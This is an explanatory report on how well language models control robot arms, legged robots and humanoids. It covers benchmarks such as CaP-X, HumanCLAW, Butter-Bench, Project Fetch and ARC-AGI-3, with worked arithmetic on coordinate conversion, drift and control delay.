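The program asks for a good grasp, approaches it from 10 cm away, closes the gripper and rises 20 cm. With the low-level functions, the model has to settle several matters that `sample_grasp_pose` and `goto_pose` had handled:

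1. **Which pixels belong to the cube.** A vision model returns candidate outlines with confidence scores. The program must pick one and have a plan for when there are none.
2. **Which grasp to use.** A grasp planner returns many candidates, and the one with the highest score may approach from the side, where the gripper could hit the table.
3. **Which coordinates the grasp is in.** The planner gives positions relative to the camera, while the arm needs positions relative to the room.
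4. **How to write the orientation.** The planner returns a rotation as a grid of nine numbers. The next function expects four numbers in a particular order.
5. **What path to take.** The program must choose a point above the cube, then the grasp point, then a point to lift to.
6. **Which joint angles reach each point.** The program must call an inverse kinematics function for every point and pass the result to the arm.

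The third decision shows how a program can run perfectly and still fail. A camera measures how far away a point is (*z*) and in which column of the image it appears (*u*). The point's sideways distance from the centre of the camera's view is

x = (u − c) × z / f

where *c* is the central column and *f* is the focal length in pixels. In an invented example, a camera looks straight down from 1 m above a table, over a spot 0.5 m in front of the robot. The cube appears in column 445 at a distance of 0.96 m, with *c* = 320 and *f* = 600, so *x* is 125 × 0.96 / 600 = 0.2 m. If the camera's sideways axis points away from the robot, the cube is 0.7 m in front of the robot and 0.04 m above the table. A program that skips the conversion treats 0.96 m as the height. The gripper then closes on air almost a metre above the table, and no error message appears.

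Neither version checks whether the cube has left the table. In one multi-turn run that Fu and colleagues describe, the model wrote this check itself. Its program found the cube again, calculated its average height and counted the lift as successful if that height was above 15 cm. Otherwise it opened the gripper, moved the arm out of the camera's way, looked again and planned a new grasp.

### Why success falls as functions disappear

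Each decision that a function used to handle is another chance for the program to make a mistake. If the program gets each of the six decisions above right 90% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets all six right only 53% of the time.

The tiers help separate the causes. S2 keeps the same functions as S1 but replaces exact positions with estimates, so the drop in success between them comes from perception. S3 removes the high-level functions. S4 removes only the examples of how to call the low-level functions, and almost every model did worse without them. The lowest tier therefore tests familiarity with a particular set of functions as well as the ability to reason about a robot. Some programs also crashed, but Fu and colleagues found that crashes explained only part of the decline, so the rest came from programs that ran but did the wrong thing.

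A model given high-level functions can still get the order of events wrong. When Fu and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open-weight model, to put a red cube on a green one, it moved the gripper above the green cube and opened it without ever having picked up the red cube. The team then trained the model by reinforcement learning in tier S1, with rewards from the simulator. In S2, its success rate rose from 4% to 44% at stacking and from 25% to 80% at lifting. On a real arm, over 25 trials, its stacking success rate rose from 12% to 76%. The trained model still called the same functions, which handled the difference between simulated and real cameras and motors.

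### Raw images and written descriptions

Seeing printed output and error messages (M1) helped most models. Adding a camera image every turn (M2) made them perform worse than in M1, even though the image shows whether the cube moved. A written description of the change (M3) helped more than either. To produce it, Fu and colleagues gave the images from before and after each program to a separate vision-language model, which described the differences and judged whether the task was complete.

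They suggest that models have rarely trained on code together with images of its physical results, and so struggle to use images while debugging a program. This is plausible, but the M3 description did more than put the image into words. It also drew on knowledge of the task, compared two moments and gave a verdict, which the M2 models had to do themselves. Gemini 3 Pro always wrote the description, so models weaker at programming also had a stronger model interpreting the images for them.

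Other results suggest that the harm from images depends on the model. When Berman and colleagues replaced the arm's camera images with descriptions by Gemini 3.1, older Claude models improved, while Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 did slightly worse. A description leaves out detail that a model good at reading images could have used. Wu and colleagues found that sharper images raised GPT-6 Astra's success rate from 65.0% to 83.3%.

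### How CaP-Agent0 recovers the loss

Fu and colleagues then built CaP-Agent0, a harness that uses only the low-level functions and needs no further model training. It keeps the written descriptions from M3 and adds a library of nine helper functions. To make the library, the team collected successful S3 programs from all twelve models and had Gemini 3 Pro pick out recurring code, such as the conversion from camera to room coordinates and the choice of a grasp from above. At each turn, CaP-Agent0 also requests three candidate programs each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and another model call combines the nine into one.

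Each addition targets a different source of failure. The descriptions show when a grasp has failed, the library removes the need to rewrite error-prone geometry, and the candidates tend to cover problems that a single program would handle only after failing. In one re-stacking run, a single model added a backup for a bad grasp only after the grasp failed, whereas the combined program included one from the start.

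The table compares CaP-Agent0 with the human programs and with OpenRUA, a later system. All figures are percentages of trials.

| Task | Human programs | CaP-Agent0 | OpenRUA with Claude Opus 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cube lift | 93 | 97 | 100 |
| Cube stack | 73 | 98 | 100 |
| Spill wipe | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Peg insertion | 80 | 0 | 100 |
| Cube re-stack | 47 | 89 | 100 |
| Two-arm lift | 94 | 74 | 99 |
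| Two-arm handover | 91 | 20 | 94 |
| Average | 82.6 | 68.3 | 99.0 |

CaP-Agent0 matched or beat the human programs on four of the seven tasks. But it could watch the result and try again, while the human programs ran once from start to finish. Its library also came from successful attempts at the same seven tasks, so these scores are weaker evidence of how it would handle new ones.

Fu and colleagues also tested CaP-Agent0 on 30 tasks from LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark that moves objects or changes instructions to see whether trained policies still work. Its average success rate was about 18%, compared with about 13% for π0.5, a leading VLA. The advantage came entirely from tasks with changed instructions, which π0.5 almost always failed. In a test with a wheeled humanoid, CaP-Agent0 picked up a radio in 56% of 25 trials, compared with 36% for a human-written program, because it could move the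 robot to get a better view.

Its complete failure at peg insertion looked like a limit of written programs, which Fu and colleagues described as brittle where contact between objects calls for continuous correction. But by October 2026, Claude Opus 5 had inserted the peg in every trial of the same test. Chu and colleagues gave it a terminal, documentation, a few starter tools and ROS 2, the standard software engineers use to reach a robot's sensors and controllers, but no specially made functions for finding or grasping objects. Across their benchmarks, it wrote its own code for processing sensor data in nearly 97% of episodes.

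A strong enough model can therefore build the missing functions itself, at least for these tasks. It is unclear how much of the gain came from the model, because the software around it and the way it could investigate the robot also changed. On unfamiliar kitchen tasks with several steps, the same system succeeded in only 28.1% of trials.

### What high-level commands give up

A high-level function makes success more likely by making some decisions in advance, but the model cannot change those decisions. With low-level functions, models in *CaP-X* wrote programs that no fixed grasping function would have allowed. One program rejected high-scoring grasps from the side and chose one from above as more reliable for picking an object up from a table. Another program, looking for a brown spill, used one vision model to point to the spill and then used that point to guide a second model. If that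 failed, the program searched for a "stain" and then for "brown liquid".

Ready-made functions also pass on their mistakes to the programs that call them. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) argues that these programs use the output of their vision functions without checking it, so the functions' accuracy limits how often the programs succeed. In the re-stacking run, the grasp function returned a point about 10 cm from the robot's base, although the cube was about 70 cm away. The model noticed the error only because a second function returned the cube's position. It then wrote a partial fix, a rule to use that position whenever a suggested grasp was too close to the base.

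Pretrained policies involve the same trade-off. *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (Yao, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 26 tasks with a two-armed mobile robot. The model succeeded in 46.7% of episodes when it chose the gripper positions itself. With access to a pretrained policy, it succeeded in 53.0% or 56.0%, depending on the policy. The two policies alone scored 41.4% and 49.2%. But neither policy overcame the model's weakness at precise work involving contact, where it scored only 11.3% by itself. The policy also followed the original instruction throughout, so the model could not instruct it to do only one part of the task.

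High-level scores also partly reflect the work of human designers. A model that lifts a cube with `sample_grasp_pose` has chosen the right function, but other people worked out how to hold the cube. Fu and colleagues therefore recommend judging models mainly on low-level functions, and later benchmarks have moved in that direction. *CodeActionBench* (2026), for example, withholds exact object positions, preset grasp targets and ready-made skills.

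Even the lowest tier of *CaP-X* includes a vision model, a grasp planner and an inverse kinematics solver, and ROS 2 builds on decades of engineering. No test of a robot measures the model alone. The right level of control depends on what the test is for. Low-level functions are better for testing what a model can work out for itself, but a real robot usually comes with a competent controller, and Berman and colleagues warn that tests without one will understate what a model could do in the world.

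## Keeping track of the body and its surroundings

A model that uses a pretrained walking policy doesn't have to keep the robot balanced, but it still has to know where the body is, a task engineers call state estimation. Berman and colleagues concluded that state estimation was the main thing holding back the models that steered the Go2 through such a policy. Many robots have sensors that help with this, but a general-purpose model often gets only a camera image.

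| Question | Sensor that helps | What a model with only a camera must do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where is the body? | Laser scanner and a map | Recognise places and add up its own movements |
| Which way does it face? | Compass or gyroscope | Compare the view before and after a turn |
| Has it arrived? | Range sensor | Judge distance from how large and how low an object appears |
| Has it hit something? | Touch or force sensor | Notice that the view hardly changes after a forward command |

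### How a small error grows

On a flat floor, three numbers describe where a body is and which way it faces: its coordinates *x* and *y* and its heading *θ*. A model that knows all three can update them without looking. If the body moves forward a distance *d*,

x' = x + d cos θ and y' = y + d sin θ

and a turn adds its angle to *θ*. This method, called dead reckoning, never removes an error that has entered the sum. If the heading is wrong by an angle *e*, the body ends up *d* sin *e* to one side. A 5 degree error over 10 metres gives 10 × sin 5° = 0.87 m, which is enough to send a robot aiming for the middle of an ordinary doorway into the wall beside it. The body covers all but 4 cm of the intended forward distance, so a check on the distance walked would not reveal the problem.

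Turns make the error in the robot's estimated position worse. Suppose a robot walks a square with 10-metre sides but turns 85 degrees at each corner instead of 90. When the model believes the robot is back at the start, the robot is 2.6 m away. After the fourth turn, its heading is also off by 20 degrees.

A camera can correct this as long as the target stays in view. With the 600-pixel focal length from the cube example, a door 5 degrees off the robot's heading appears 600 × tan 5° = 52 pixels from the centre of the image. A model that notices the offset can turn towards the door, and the earlier error no longer matters. Drift matters most when the target is round a corner or behind the body. One of Berman and colleagues' navigation tasks tests this by having the model follow coloured markers along a winding path, then removing the markers and requiring it to bring the robot back to where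 it started.

### HumanCLAW

In *HumanCLAW*, the model picks a skill every half second and separate software carries it out, so a failure points to a wrong decision rather than a stumble. Siyao and colleagues gave the model eight skills, including walking a given distance, sitting at a given height and stopping. A motion generator trained on recordings of human movement converts each choice into whole-body motion. On average, it delivered 97% of the commanded walking distance and 99% of the commanded turn. The simulator then moves the body at the speeds this motion implies, without calculating forces at the joints, so the body can't topple.

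The benchmark has 1,218 episodes in 41 simulated houses. In each one, the model has 100 steps to find an object of a given type, bring the body within 20 cm of it and stop. In 597 episodes the object is a bed, couch or toilet, and the model must also sit on it. The table shows the results for all nine models in August 2026, as percentages of episodes. The last column covers only the 597 episodes that involve sitting.

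| Model | Target in view | In view and recognised | Within 20 cm | Within 20 cm and stopped | Sat on it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 | 69.9 | 64.9 | 44.7 | 42.4 | 16.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 67.7 | 58.1 | 35.6 | 28.7 | 11.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 66.4 | 58.5 | 23.6 | 21.6 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 63.2 | 55.1 | 27.7 | 13.9 | 3.4 |
| Claude 4.8 | 55.7 | 32.6 | 13.5 | 8.6 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 62.8 | 51.0 | 34.8 | 20.9 | 0.2 |
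| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 59.0 | 44.6 | 14.0 | 5.8 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 48.9 | 37.8 | 17.7 | 13.5 | 0.0 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 59.1 | 46.8 | 12.6 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

The target was visible in 69.9% of Gemini 3.1's episodes, and the model recognised it in 64.9%. Siyao and colleagues conclude from this 5-point difference that recognition is not the bottleneck. Their conclusion is fair for the leading models, but Claude 4.8 had a 23-point difference and plainly lost many episodes by failing to recognise the target.

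The models also differ in how they fail to reach the target. GPT-5.5 stopped within 20 cm of it only half the times it got that close. Gemini 3.1 nearly always stopped when it got that close, but often didn't get that close. The strict 20 cm limit explains only part of this, since widening it to 1 m raised Gemini 3.1's success rate from 42.4% to just 52.5%.

Across the nine models, 3,706 episodes failed after the model had found its target. In 30% of these, the model declared arrival too early. In 20%, the body came within 20 cm of the target but the model never stopped it. In 14%, the model kept ordering the body to move while it was stuck against an obstacle. In 16%, the model turned away and lost sight of the target, and in 9% it kept reporting the target after it had left the view.

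Siyao and colleagues attribute the 20% and the 14% to a lack of "body awareness". But these labels were assigned by fixed rules applied to the logs, and the rules describe only behaviour. A body that brushes past a sofa on its way elsewhere gets the same label as one whose model hasn't noticed that the body has arrived.

Sitting down was harder still. In 726 episodes the models brought the body to a seat and stopped, but in 513 of those the body then failed to sit on it. In 58% of these failures the body sat down on nothing, and in 14% it landed on the floor or the wrong object. The body has to turn its back to the seat before sitting, so the model must rely on its memory of where the seat is and can't see it to correct errors.

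Collisions were frequent. Not counting feet on the floor, some part of the body, most often the legs, was touching something in 35% to 51% of steps. In one episode an arm knocked over a chair that had been clearly visible a few frames earlier. Limited sensing causes collisions outside simulation too. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) attributes several collisions by real robots to a narrow field of view and the lack of any sensor that measures the shape of the surroundings.

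Siyao and colleagues also tested Gemma 4 31B on 100 of the episodes with parts of its harness removed. Before the model uses certain skills, the harness gives it a short separate prompt to check, from the current image alone, whether the move makes sense, for example whether the body has arrived before it stops. Without this check, the model reached the target and stopped in only 2% of episodes, down from 27%, though it still found the target in 51%, down from 58%. The model could evidently judge its position better when prompted about it directly, without the long record of its earlier actions.

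Removing the 10-step text history cut success at reaching the target from about 26% to 11%. Extending the history to 100 steps left success at about 26%, and supplying ten past images cut it to 13%.

The models in the table predate GPT-6 Astra and its successors, and newer models do better at simple navigation. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested several of them on controlling a simulated G1 in November. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode without moving a package. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71.0 out of 100 across ten household and industrial tasks, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 at 57.5. Each model had five practice episodes per task and could keep its notes and code, so these scores are not comparable with *HumanCLAW*'s. The models still had difficulty placing objects, and got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in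 90 episodes.

### Butter-Bench

An earlier test gave the models much more help with keeping track of their position. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) put language models in charge of a small wheeled robot, fitted with a tray, in an office. The robot had a laser scanner and standard software that built a map and tracked the robot's place on it. A model could view the map, send the robot to chosen coordinates, drive or rotate it by a set amount, take photographs and exchange messages with people.

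The overall job was to "pass the butter", and five of the six tasks covered parts of it:

- finding packages near the exit
- working out which package held the butter
- noticing that the person who wanted it had left their desk
- waiting for that person to confirm that they had taken it
- planning a long route in moves of at most 4 m

The sixth task was the whole delivery. Each model had five attempts at each task. Three people did the same tasks by remote control, without knowing the layout beforehand.

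In October 2025, people completed 95% of the tasks on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 40%, Claude Opus 4.1 37%, GPT-5 30%, Gemini ER 1.5 27%, Grok 4 23% and Llama 4 Maverick 7%. No model ever detected that the person had left the desk. The map gave the desk's position correctly, but the models didn't use the camera to check whether anyone was there.

The models planned routes badly even though the software tracked the robot's position. They repeatedly chose points on a straight line to the kitchen, ignoring the walls in between. Claude Opus 4.1 reached the kitchen in three of its five attempts, but Sharrock and colleagues attributed this to luck, because its failed moves had let the robot drift round a corner until the kitchen was within range.

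The same model got lost while looking at the packages. It turned the robot 45 degrees to the right, decided that it had overshot, and turned 90 degrees to the left twice. It then reported that it was lost and gave up. It could have restored the original view by turning 135 degrees to the right, but it did not add up the turns recorded in its text history.

The models also had patchy knowledge of the robot's body. Before the team told them that the robot had wheels, the models tried to take it down stairs. Afterwards they avoided stairs they recognised, but one model drove the robot closer to some stairs to photograph them, misjudged the movement and sent it over the edge.

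Google tuned Gemini ER 1.5 for "embodied reasoning", meaning reasoning about space and physical tasks, yet it succeeded in 8 of 30 attempts, while the general Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 12. Sharrock and colleagues conclude that this tuning did not improve practical intelligence, but the evidence is thin. A difference of four successes could easily be chance. Google also didn't specify whether it built Gemini ER 1.5 on Gemini 2.5 Pro or on the smaller Flash model, and the tuned model's response times resemble Flash's.

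A newer test by the same company has the same ambiguity. In Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, a model draws an apartment's floor plan from about 20 photographs, and scores are scaled so that random plans get 0 and a perfect plan gets 1. On the October 2026 leaderboard, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.265, while the tuned Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 did no better than random. The untuned Gemini 3 Flash also did no better than random, so the size of the underlying model could again explain the difference.

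### Compass, cursor and depth map

Berman and colleagues added one piece of information at a time and measured how much it helped. For the simulated Go2, they tried a compass, which printed the robot's heading in degrees beside each camera frame. They also tried a crosshair at the centre of the image, a coloured overlay showing depth, and the view from a camera following behind the robot instead of its own forward view.

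The compass raised the score of every configuration tested. This fits the arithmetic above, because a model that reads "85°" after ordering a 90-degree turn can order the missing 5 degrees. However, the printed heading was exact, and a real robot's heading sensor can drift too.

The crosshair and the depth overlay made little difference, though the overlay slightly hurt the stronger models. The camera that followed the robot raised Claude Mythos Preview's score by 10.7 points and Opus 4.7's by 5.8, but lowered Opus 4.6's by 3.6. It tended to help with tasks that required tracking the robot's position over time, and to hurt when the model had to judge from the forward view whether a turn was complete.

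On the arm, the cursor that reported the object and distance at a chosen point helped every model. It accounted for the rise described earlier in Mythos Preview's success rate, from 6% (3 of 50 attempts) to 32% (16 of 50). Depth maps and labelled outlines of the objects had almost no effect.

Runs with a physical Go2 show that a visual aid can help a model but also mislead it. In one run, Opus 4.6 noticed that the hallway was drifting to the left of the crosshair, concluded that the robot was facing too far right and corrected the heading. In another, it saw a small bin to the left of the crosshair and judged the way clear. The bin was actually directly in front of the robot, which caught a leg in it and dragged it for a couple of metres.

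The crosshair marks the line the robot is walking along, but not the width of its body. In an invented example, a robot 30 cm wide walks towards a bin whose centre is 1 m ahead and 10 cm to the left. With the same 600-pixel camera, the bin's centre appears 60 pixels to the left of the crosshair. The robot still hits the bin because its body extends 15 cm to either side of the line.

### The office loop

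Berman and colleagues also asked models to walk the physical Go2 once round the hallways of an office, using vision alone. Every model failed, whatever harness and extra help the team provided. Sometimes a model missed a turn and walked the robot past the opening of a corridor. At other times it wrongly judged that the robot had turned and was well into the next corridor, so it turned the robot again or sent it the wrong way. Even after a successful turn into a corridor, an overshoot or undershoot could confuse the model, which usually ended up walking the robot back the way it had come.

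This was an informal test, and the team doesn't say how many attempts it made. Each part of the route is easy, and a person who had never seen the building could walk it. The route is hard for a model because office corridors look much alike. An image of a corridor doesn't show whether the robot has already turned the corner, so the model has to keep track of that from earlier steps.

### Sight, memory or a reference frame

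Poor sight explains some of these failures, especially in older models, but it can't be the whole explanation. The depth map contained the distance to every point in the image and helped little, while the cursor reported the distance to only one point at a time and helped a great deal. Berman and colleagues infer that models mainly need better orientation, not a different view of the scene. However, the following camera helped the two newest Claude models, which is some evidence against this.

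The compass and the cursor also both help a model convert what it sees into movement commands. Commands to a robot are in metres and degrees, while positions in an image are in pixels. To convert between them, a model needs a reference frame, a single set of directions and distances in which it can place the body, the target and the next movement. The compass gives the body's heading in such a frame, and the cursor labels a particular object with a distance. With the crosshair and the coloured overlay, the model has to do the conversion itself.

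A simpler explanation is that the heading and the distance both reached the models as text, and language models may read numbers better than colours. Printing the depth map as a grid of distances would help to separate the two explanations. If the grid also failed, the difficulty would lie in connecting distances to objects and movements, not in reading them.

Memory matters too, but storing more of the past is not enough. Longer histories didn't help Gemma 4 31B, and Claude Opus 4.1 got lost even with a full list of its turns. Both had a record of events but needed to use it to keep a running estimate of their position. Storing selected memories may work better. 智东西's *加州理工学院联合斯坦福推具身系统，让GPT-6 Astra帮人干活了* (2026), a Chinese press report, describes HomeBody, a system from Caltech and Stanford that gives GPT-6 Astra a lasting spatial memory. In a video, a G1 humanoid is asked for medicine that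 is out of its view. The system uses stored images to locate the right drawer, and the robot opens it and hands over the medicine. The video is heavily sped up, and a single demonstration doesn't show how often this works.

A reference frame is not enough either, at least for the models of 2025. The *Butter-Bench* robot had a map, coordinates and its own position, but the models still planned routes through walls. Newer models are much better at assembling a map. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 0.586 on *Blueprint-Bench 2*, level with people, although the human figure comes from only 12 of the 50 apartments. However, Andon Labs accepts floor plans that are rotated or mirrored. This is reasonable for testing whether a model knows which rooms connect, but a robot following a mirrored plan would turn left where it should turn right.

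## Learning an unfamiliar control by using it

A model that misjudges the length of a robot's stride can still get the robot to a door by repeatedly checking its progress. If the model also revises its estimate of what a command does, it will need fewer commands next time. With some controls, it can't succeed at all until it revises that estimate.

### Estimating the gain

Suppose a robot faces 30 degrees to the right of a door, and the model orders a 30-degree turn to the left. The gain, *g*, is the turn the robot makes divided by the turn the model ordered. If the model always orders a turn equal to the full error, each command multiplies the error by (1 − *g*), as in the stride example. With *g* = 0.7, perhaps because the robot's feet slip, the error falls from 30 degrees to 9, then 2.7. But if the interface swaps left and right, *g* = −1 and the error doubles with each command, to 60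 degrees and then 120.

A model that learns can use the first turn to measure the gain, *g*. It ordered 30 degrees and the error fell by 21, so *g* is 21/30 = 0.7. To remove the remaining 9 degrees, it should order 9/0.7 = 12.9 degrees. In the reversed case, the error grew by 30 degrees, so *g* is −1 and the model should order a 60-degree turn to the right, which turns the robot to face the door.

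This works only if the model reads the result accurately. Suppose that after the first turn it estimates that 15 degrees remain when only 9 do. It then calculates *g* as 0.5 and orders 15/0.5 = 30 degrees. The robot turns 21 and ends up 12 degrees past the door. If the model had ordered the 15 degrees it thought it needed, the robot would have ended up only 1.5 degrees past the door. Learning from one poor observation can therefore be worse than not learning. This is another reason a printed compass heading helped every model that Berman and colleagues tried it on.

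Two of their navigation tasks test parts of this skill. In one, the model orders a turn, then must notice from the next camera frame that the robot has not turned far enough and correct it. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 24 points higher than Opus 4.6 on this task. In the other, invisible walls block the direct path to a goal the model can see, so it must infer the obstacle from the robot's failure to advance. Opus 4.7 did worse on this one, scoring 3% against Opus 4.6's 15%. A third task is harder to learn from because the experimenters steadily increase the robot's drift from its commands during a patrol, so an estimate made at the start goes out of date.

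### Why delay matters

In some systems, errors grow while the model is deciding what to do. An inverted pendulum, for example, is a weight on top of a rod that pivots at its lower end. Once it begins to fall, its lean grows by a factor of *e* (about 2.7) every √(length / gravity) seconds while the angle is small. For a one-metre rod, that is √(1 / 9.8), or about 0.32 seconds. At that rate, the lean would grow by a factor of roughly e^9.4, or 12,000, during a three-second reply. The formula is inaccurate at large angles, but the pendulum would have fallen by then, so even a perfect correction would arrive far too late.

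At 83 commands a second, the rate Berman and colleagues gave for legged robots, the same lean grows by only about 4% between commands. Without extended reasoning, the models managed 0.2 to 0.4 commands a second, which is about 200 to 400 times too slow. With a high reasoning setting, Opus 4.6 and 4.7 typically took 15 to 60 seconds per reply. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) advertises a fast mode that produces text up to 2.5 times faster, which would cut a 200-fold shortfall to 80-fold at best.

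Delay can also spoil a correction when nothing is falling over. Suppose the gain is exactly 1, but each camera image is one command old. The robot is 30 degrees off, so the model commands a 30-degree turn, and the robot now faces the door. The next image still shows the old error, so the model commands another 30 degrees and turns the robot away again. The robot then keeps swinging between 30 degrees on one side and 30 degrees on the other. It would settle if the model corrected half the visible error each time or waited for a fresh image.

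Slow control is good enough when little changes between commands, as with an arm bolted to a table. Berman and colleagues consider it plausible to use language models to control such arms already, in laboratories or light manufacturing. A legged robot can also wait for its next command if a trained policy keeps it standing. But if it keeps walking at half a metre per second, it covers 1.5 metres while the model takes three seconds to reply, which is too far in a corridor with people in it. Balancing requires corrections faster than the model can make, so a program or a trained policy has to make them.

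### Practice within a session

Berman and colleagues paused the simulator while the models prepared their commands, so that they could look for learning without interference from delay. On the pendulum and the pinball-like TwinFlipper, first attempts were about equally good across model generations, with Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 doing very slightly better than later models. Claude Mythos Preview was an exception, since many of its first attempts at the pendulum were already sound. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 pulled ahead on later attempts because they changed their approach after a failure.

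These gains from retries are probably real, but their size is hard to estimate. The team compared each model's average first attempt with its average best attempt, and the best of several attempts will usually beat the first by luck alone. A model that varied its approach more would show a larger gain even if it learned nothing. Comparing first attempts with last ones would have measured learning more directly.

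A navigation task gives better evidence. The model sees an overhead map of an L-shaped hallway and must write every movement command before the robot sets off, with no camera and no chance to correct. The map showed the models where to go but not how far the robot would move on a given command, and most of them struggled without practice. All the models improved after practice runs on the same course. Mythos Preview did well after one run, the Opus models needed several, and smaller models also learned the course eventually.

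Neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 completed a longer course, even after 20 practice runs. Berman and colleagues conclude that the models learn a particular sequence of commands and are not yet general planners. That is plausible, but a longer open-loop plan also has more chances to go wrong. If each command has a 95% chance of being accurate enough, a plan of 5 commands works 77% of the time and a plan of 40 works 13% of the time, so a model could fail a long course even if it had learned the controls fairly well.

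The team also tested how much models relied on earlier parts of an episode. In runs with the robot arm, they kept the first 10 turns and the latest 6 or 12, and deleted everything in between. Only Opus 4.6 did significantly worse. Mythos Preview was not significantly affected, and some weaker models improved, perhaps because the long history had confused them. Berman and colleagues infer that the models adapt mainly to the last few steps.

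However, the experiment did not delete the turns in which a model would first learn what its commands do. When the team also deleted the very first turn, models stopped following basic conventions and repeated themselves, so some early information clearly mattered. Success rates may also have been too low to reveal an effect. Even the best model succeeded in only 11 of 200 attempts, and a fall from 11 to 5 could easily be chance.

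Extra reasoning made little difference to most results. On the toy problems, newer models did slightly worse with a larger reasoning budget, and Berman and colleagues suspect that they overcomplicated simple tasks. GPT-5.4 was the only model to benefit significantly on the legged robots. Mythos Preview improved on navigation, from 40.2 on its low adaptive setting to 54.1 on its maximum, but navigation also involves planning a route and remembering where the robot has been. Delay can't explain the small effect on the legged robots, because the simulator waited while the models reasoned. A better explanation is that a model cannot deduce a gain it has never observed, so it has to send a command and measure what happens.

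### Project Fetch

Anthropic, which develops Claude, has twice tested how quickly newcomers can get a physical robot under control. *Project Fetch* (2025) describes a test in August 2025 in which eight Anthropic researchers and engineers, none of them robotics experts, spent a day trying to make Unitree Go2 robots fetch beach balls. The company randomly assigned four to a team with access to Claude and four to a team without it.

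Both teams first used the manufacturer's handheld controller to bring the ball back to a patch of fake grass. They then had to connect their own computers to the robot, read data from its camera and laser scanner, and write a program to drive it. Finally, they had to program the robot to find and fetch the ball by itself. The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long.

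Claude helped most with connecting to the robot. There are several ways to connect, and some of the advice online is wrong. The team without Claude believed a false claim, ruled out the easiest method and still had no connection by lunch. The organisers eventually gave it a hint. After that, that team was faster than the team with Claude at writing a control program and plotting the robot's position, although its program showed only occasional still images, while the other team's streamed video.

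The team with Claude had an accident that shows the danger of open-loop commands. It told its robot to walk at one metre per second for five seconds, but the other team's table was less than five metres away. The robot walked straight towards the table until an organiser grabbed it and switched it off. The command worked as intended. The team had made an arithmetic mistake, but a program that checked the distance ahead would have stopped the robot.

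In the second phase of *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, June 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 worked without a human team. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, entered the first prompt, and approved commands and the move from one task to the next. Claude Opus 4.1, which had helped the 2025 team, could not do the tasks alone and got stuck connecting to the robot.

| | Four tasks that both human teams completed | Lines of code over the whole exercise |
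| --- | --- | --- |
| Team without Claude | 361 minutes | 1,136 |
| Team with Claude | 181 minutes | 10,309 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone | 9 minutes 35 seconds | 1,045 |

Opus 4.7's time is an average over three trials with similar times, while each human time comes from a single team. Still, luck can't plausibly explain a 19-fold difference between Opus 4.7 and the faster team. The model chose an outdated algorithm for detecting the ball, which is probably why one trial took noticeably longer at that step.

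Opus 4.7 got the robot behind the ball and lined it up for a push towards the grass, but it controlled the pushes poorly and did not bring the ball home. The volunteers had managed to do so in 2025 with the handheld controller after some practice. Ilie and colleagues explain that a person steering by hand sees the ball go off course, relates the error to the last command and adjusts the next one.

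The comparison is not quite fair to Opus 4.7, because it was writing a program to fetch the ball, and the volunteers who tried to write one also failed. A researcher with more robotics experience succeeded. The results therefore show both that the model has a weakness and that steering by hand is easier than programming the same behaviour. Ilie and colleagues think Claude could probably write a working program with more time and additional software.

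One part of the job took minutes, while another didn't work at all. The knowledge needed to connect a camera is written down in manuals, code libraries and forum posts. A failed attempt usually produces an error message and leaves the robot as it was, so the model can try again at once. A successful attempt produces an image, which confirms that the connection works.

A push on a ball has none of these advantages. In an invented example, a robot with a narrow nose pushes a beach ball with a radius of 20 cm, touching it 2 cm to one side of the centre line. Ignoring friction, the ball moves off at an angle to the push whose sine is 2/20, so after 5 metres it is 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 metres off course. Touching the ball at a slightly different point sends it in a different direction, so the gain measured on one push is a poor guide to the next. A failed push also moves the ball, and the model can't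 undo that. The robot's manuals don't cover how a particular ball rolls on a particular floor, and the ball may still be moving when the next image arrives.

### ARC-AGI-3

Researchers can also test how a model learns controls in settings without delayed responses, slipping feet or rolling balls. In March 2026, Chollet introduced ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games that come with no instructions. At each step, the model receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and a list of permitted actions, according to Zeng, Wang and colleagues in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. The model has to find out what each action does, which cells make up an object and what counts as winning.

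The score compares how many actions a model takes on each level with a human baseline. The forum user momom2 objects that the formula penalises below-human play quadratically for no good reason and gives the hardest levels more weight. Under a quadratic penalty, a model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets a quarter of the credit, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. A model can therefore complete levels and still get a very low score.

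ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, first used the second-best human player as the baseline. This was so strict that one unlucky early choice could dominate a score, according to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. The baseline is now the median number of actions among people who completed the level, from tests with about 500 members of the public. ARC Prize also says that humans can solve 100% of the games, but this does not mean that a typical person scores 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

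In March the best models scored below 1%. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games, and OpenAI found that the official harness was lowering its score. After every action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, leaving only a record of moves and brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, which summarises a long history, the same model scored 38.3% and wrote about a sixth as much text.

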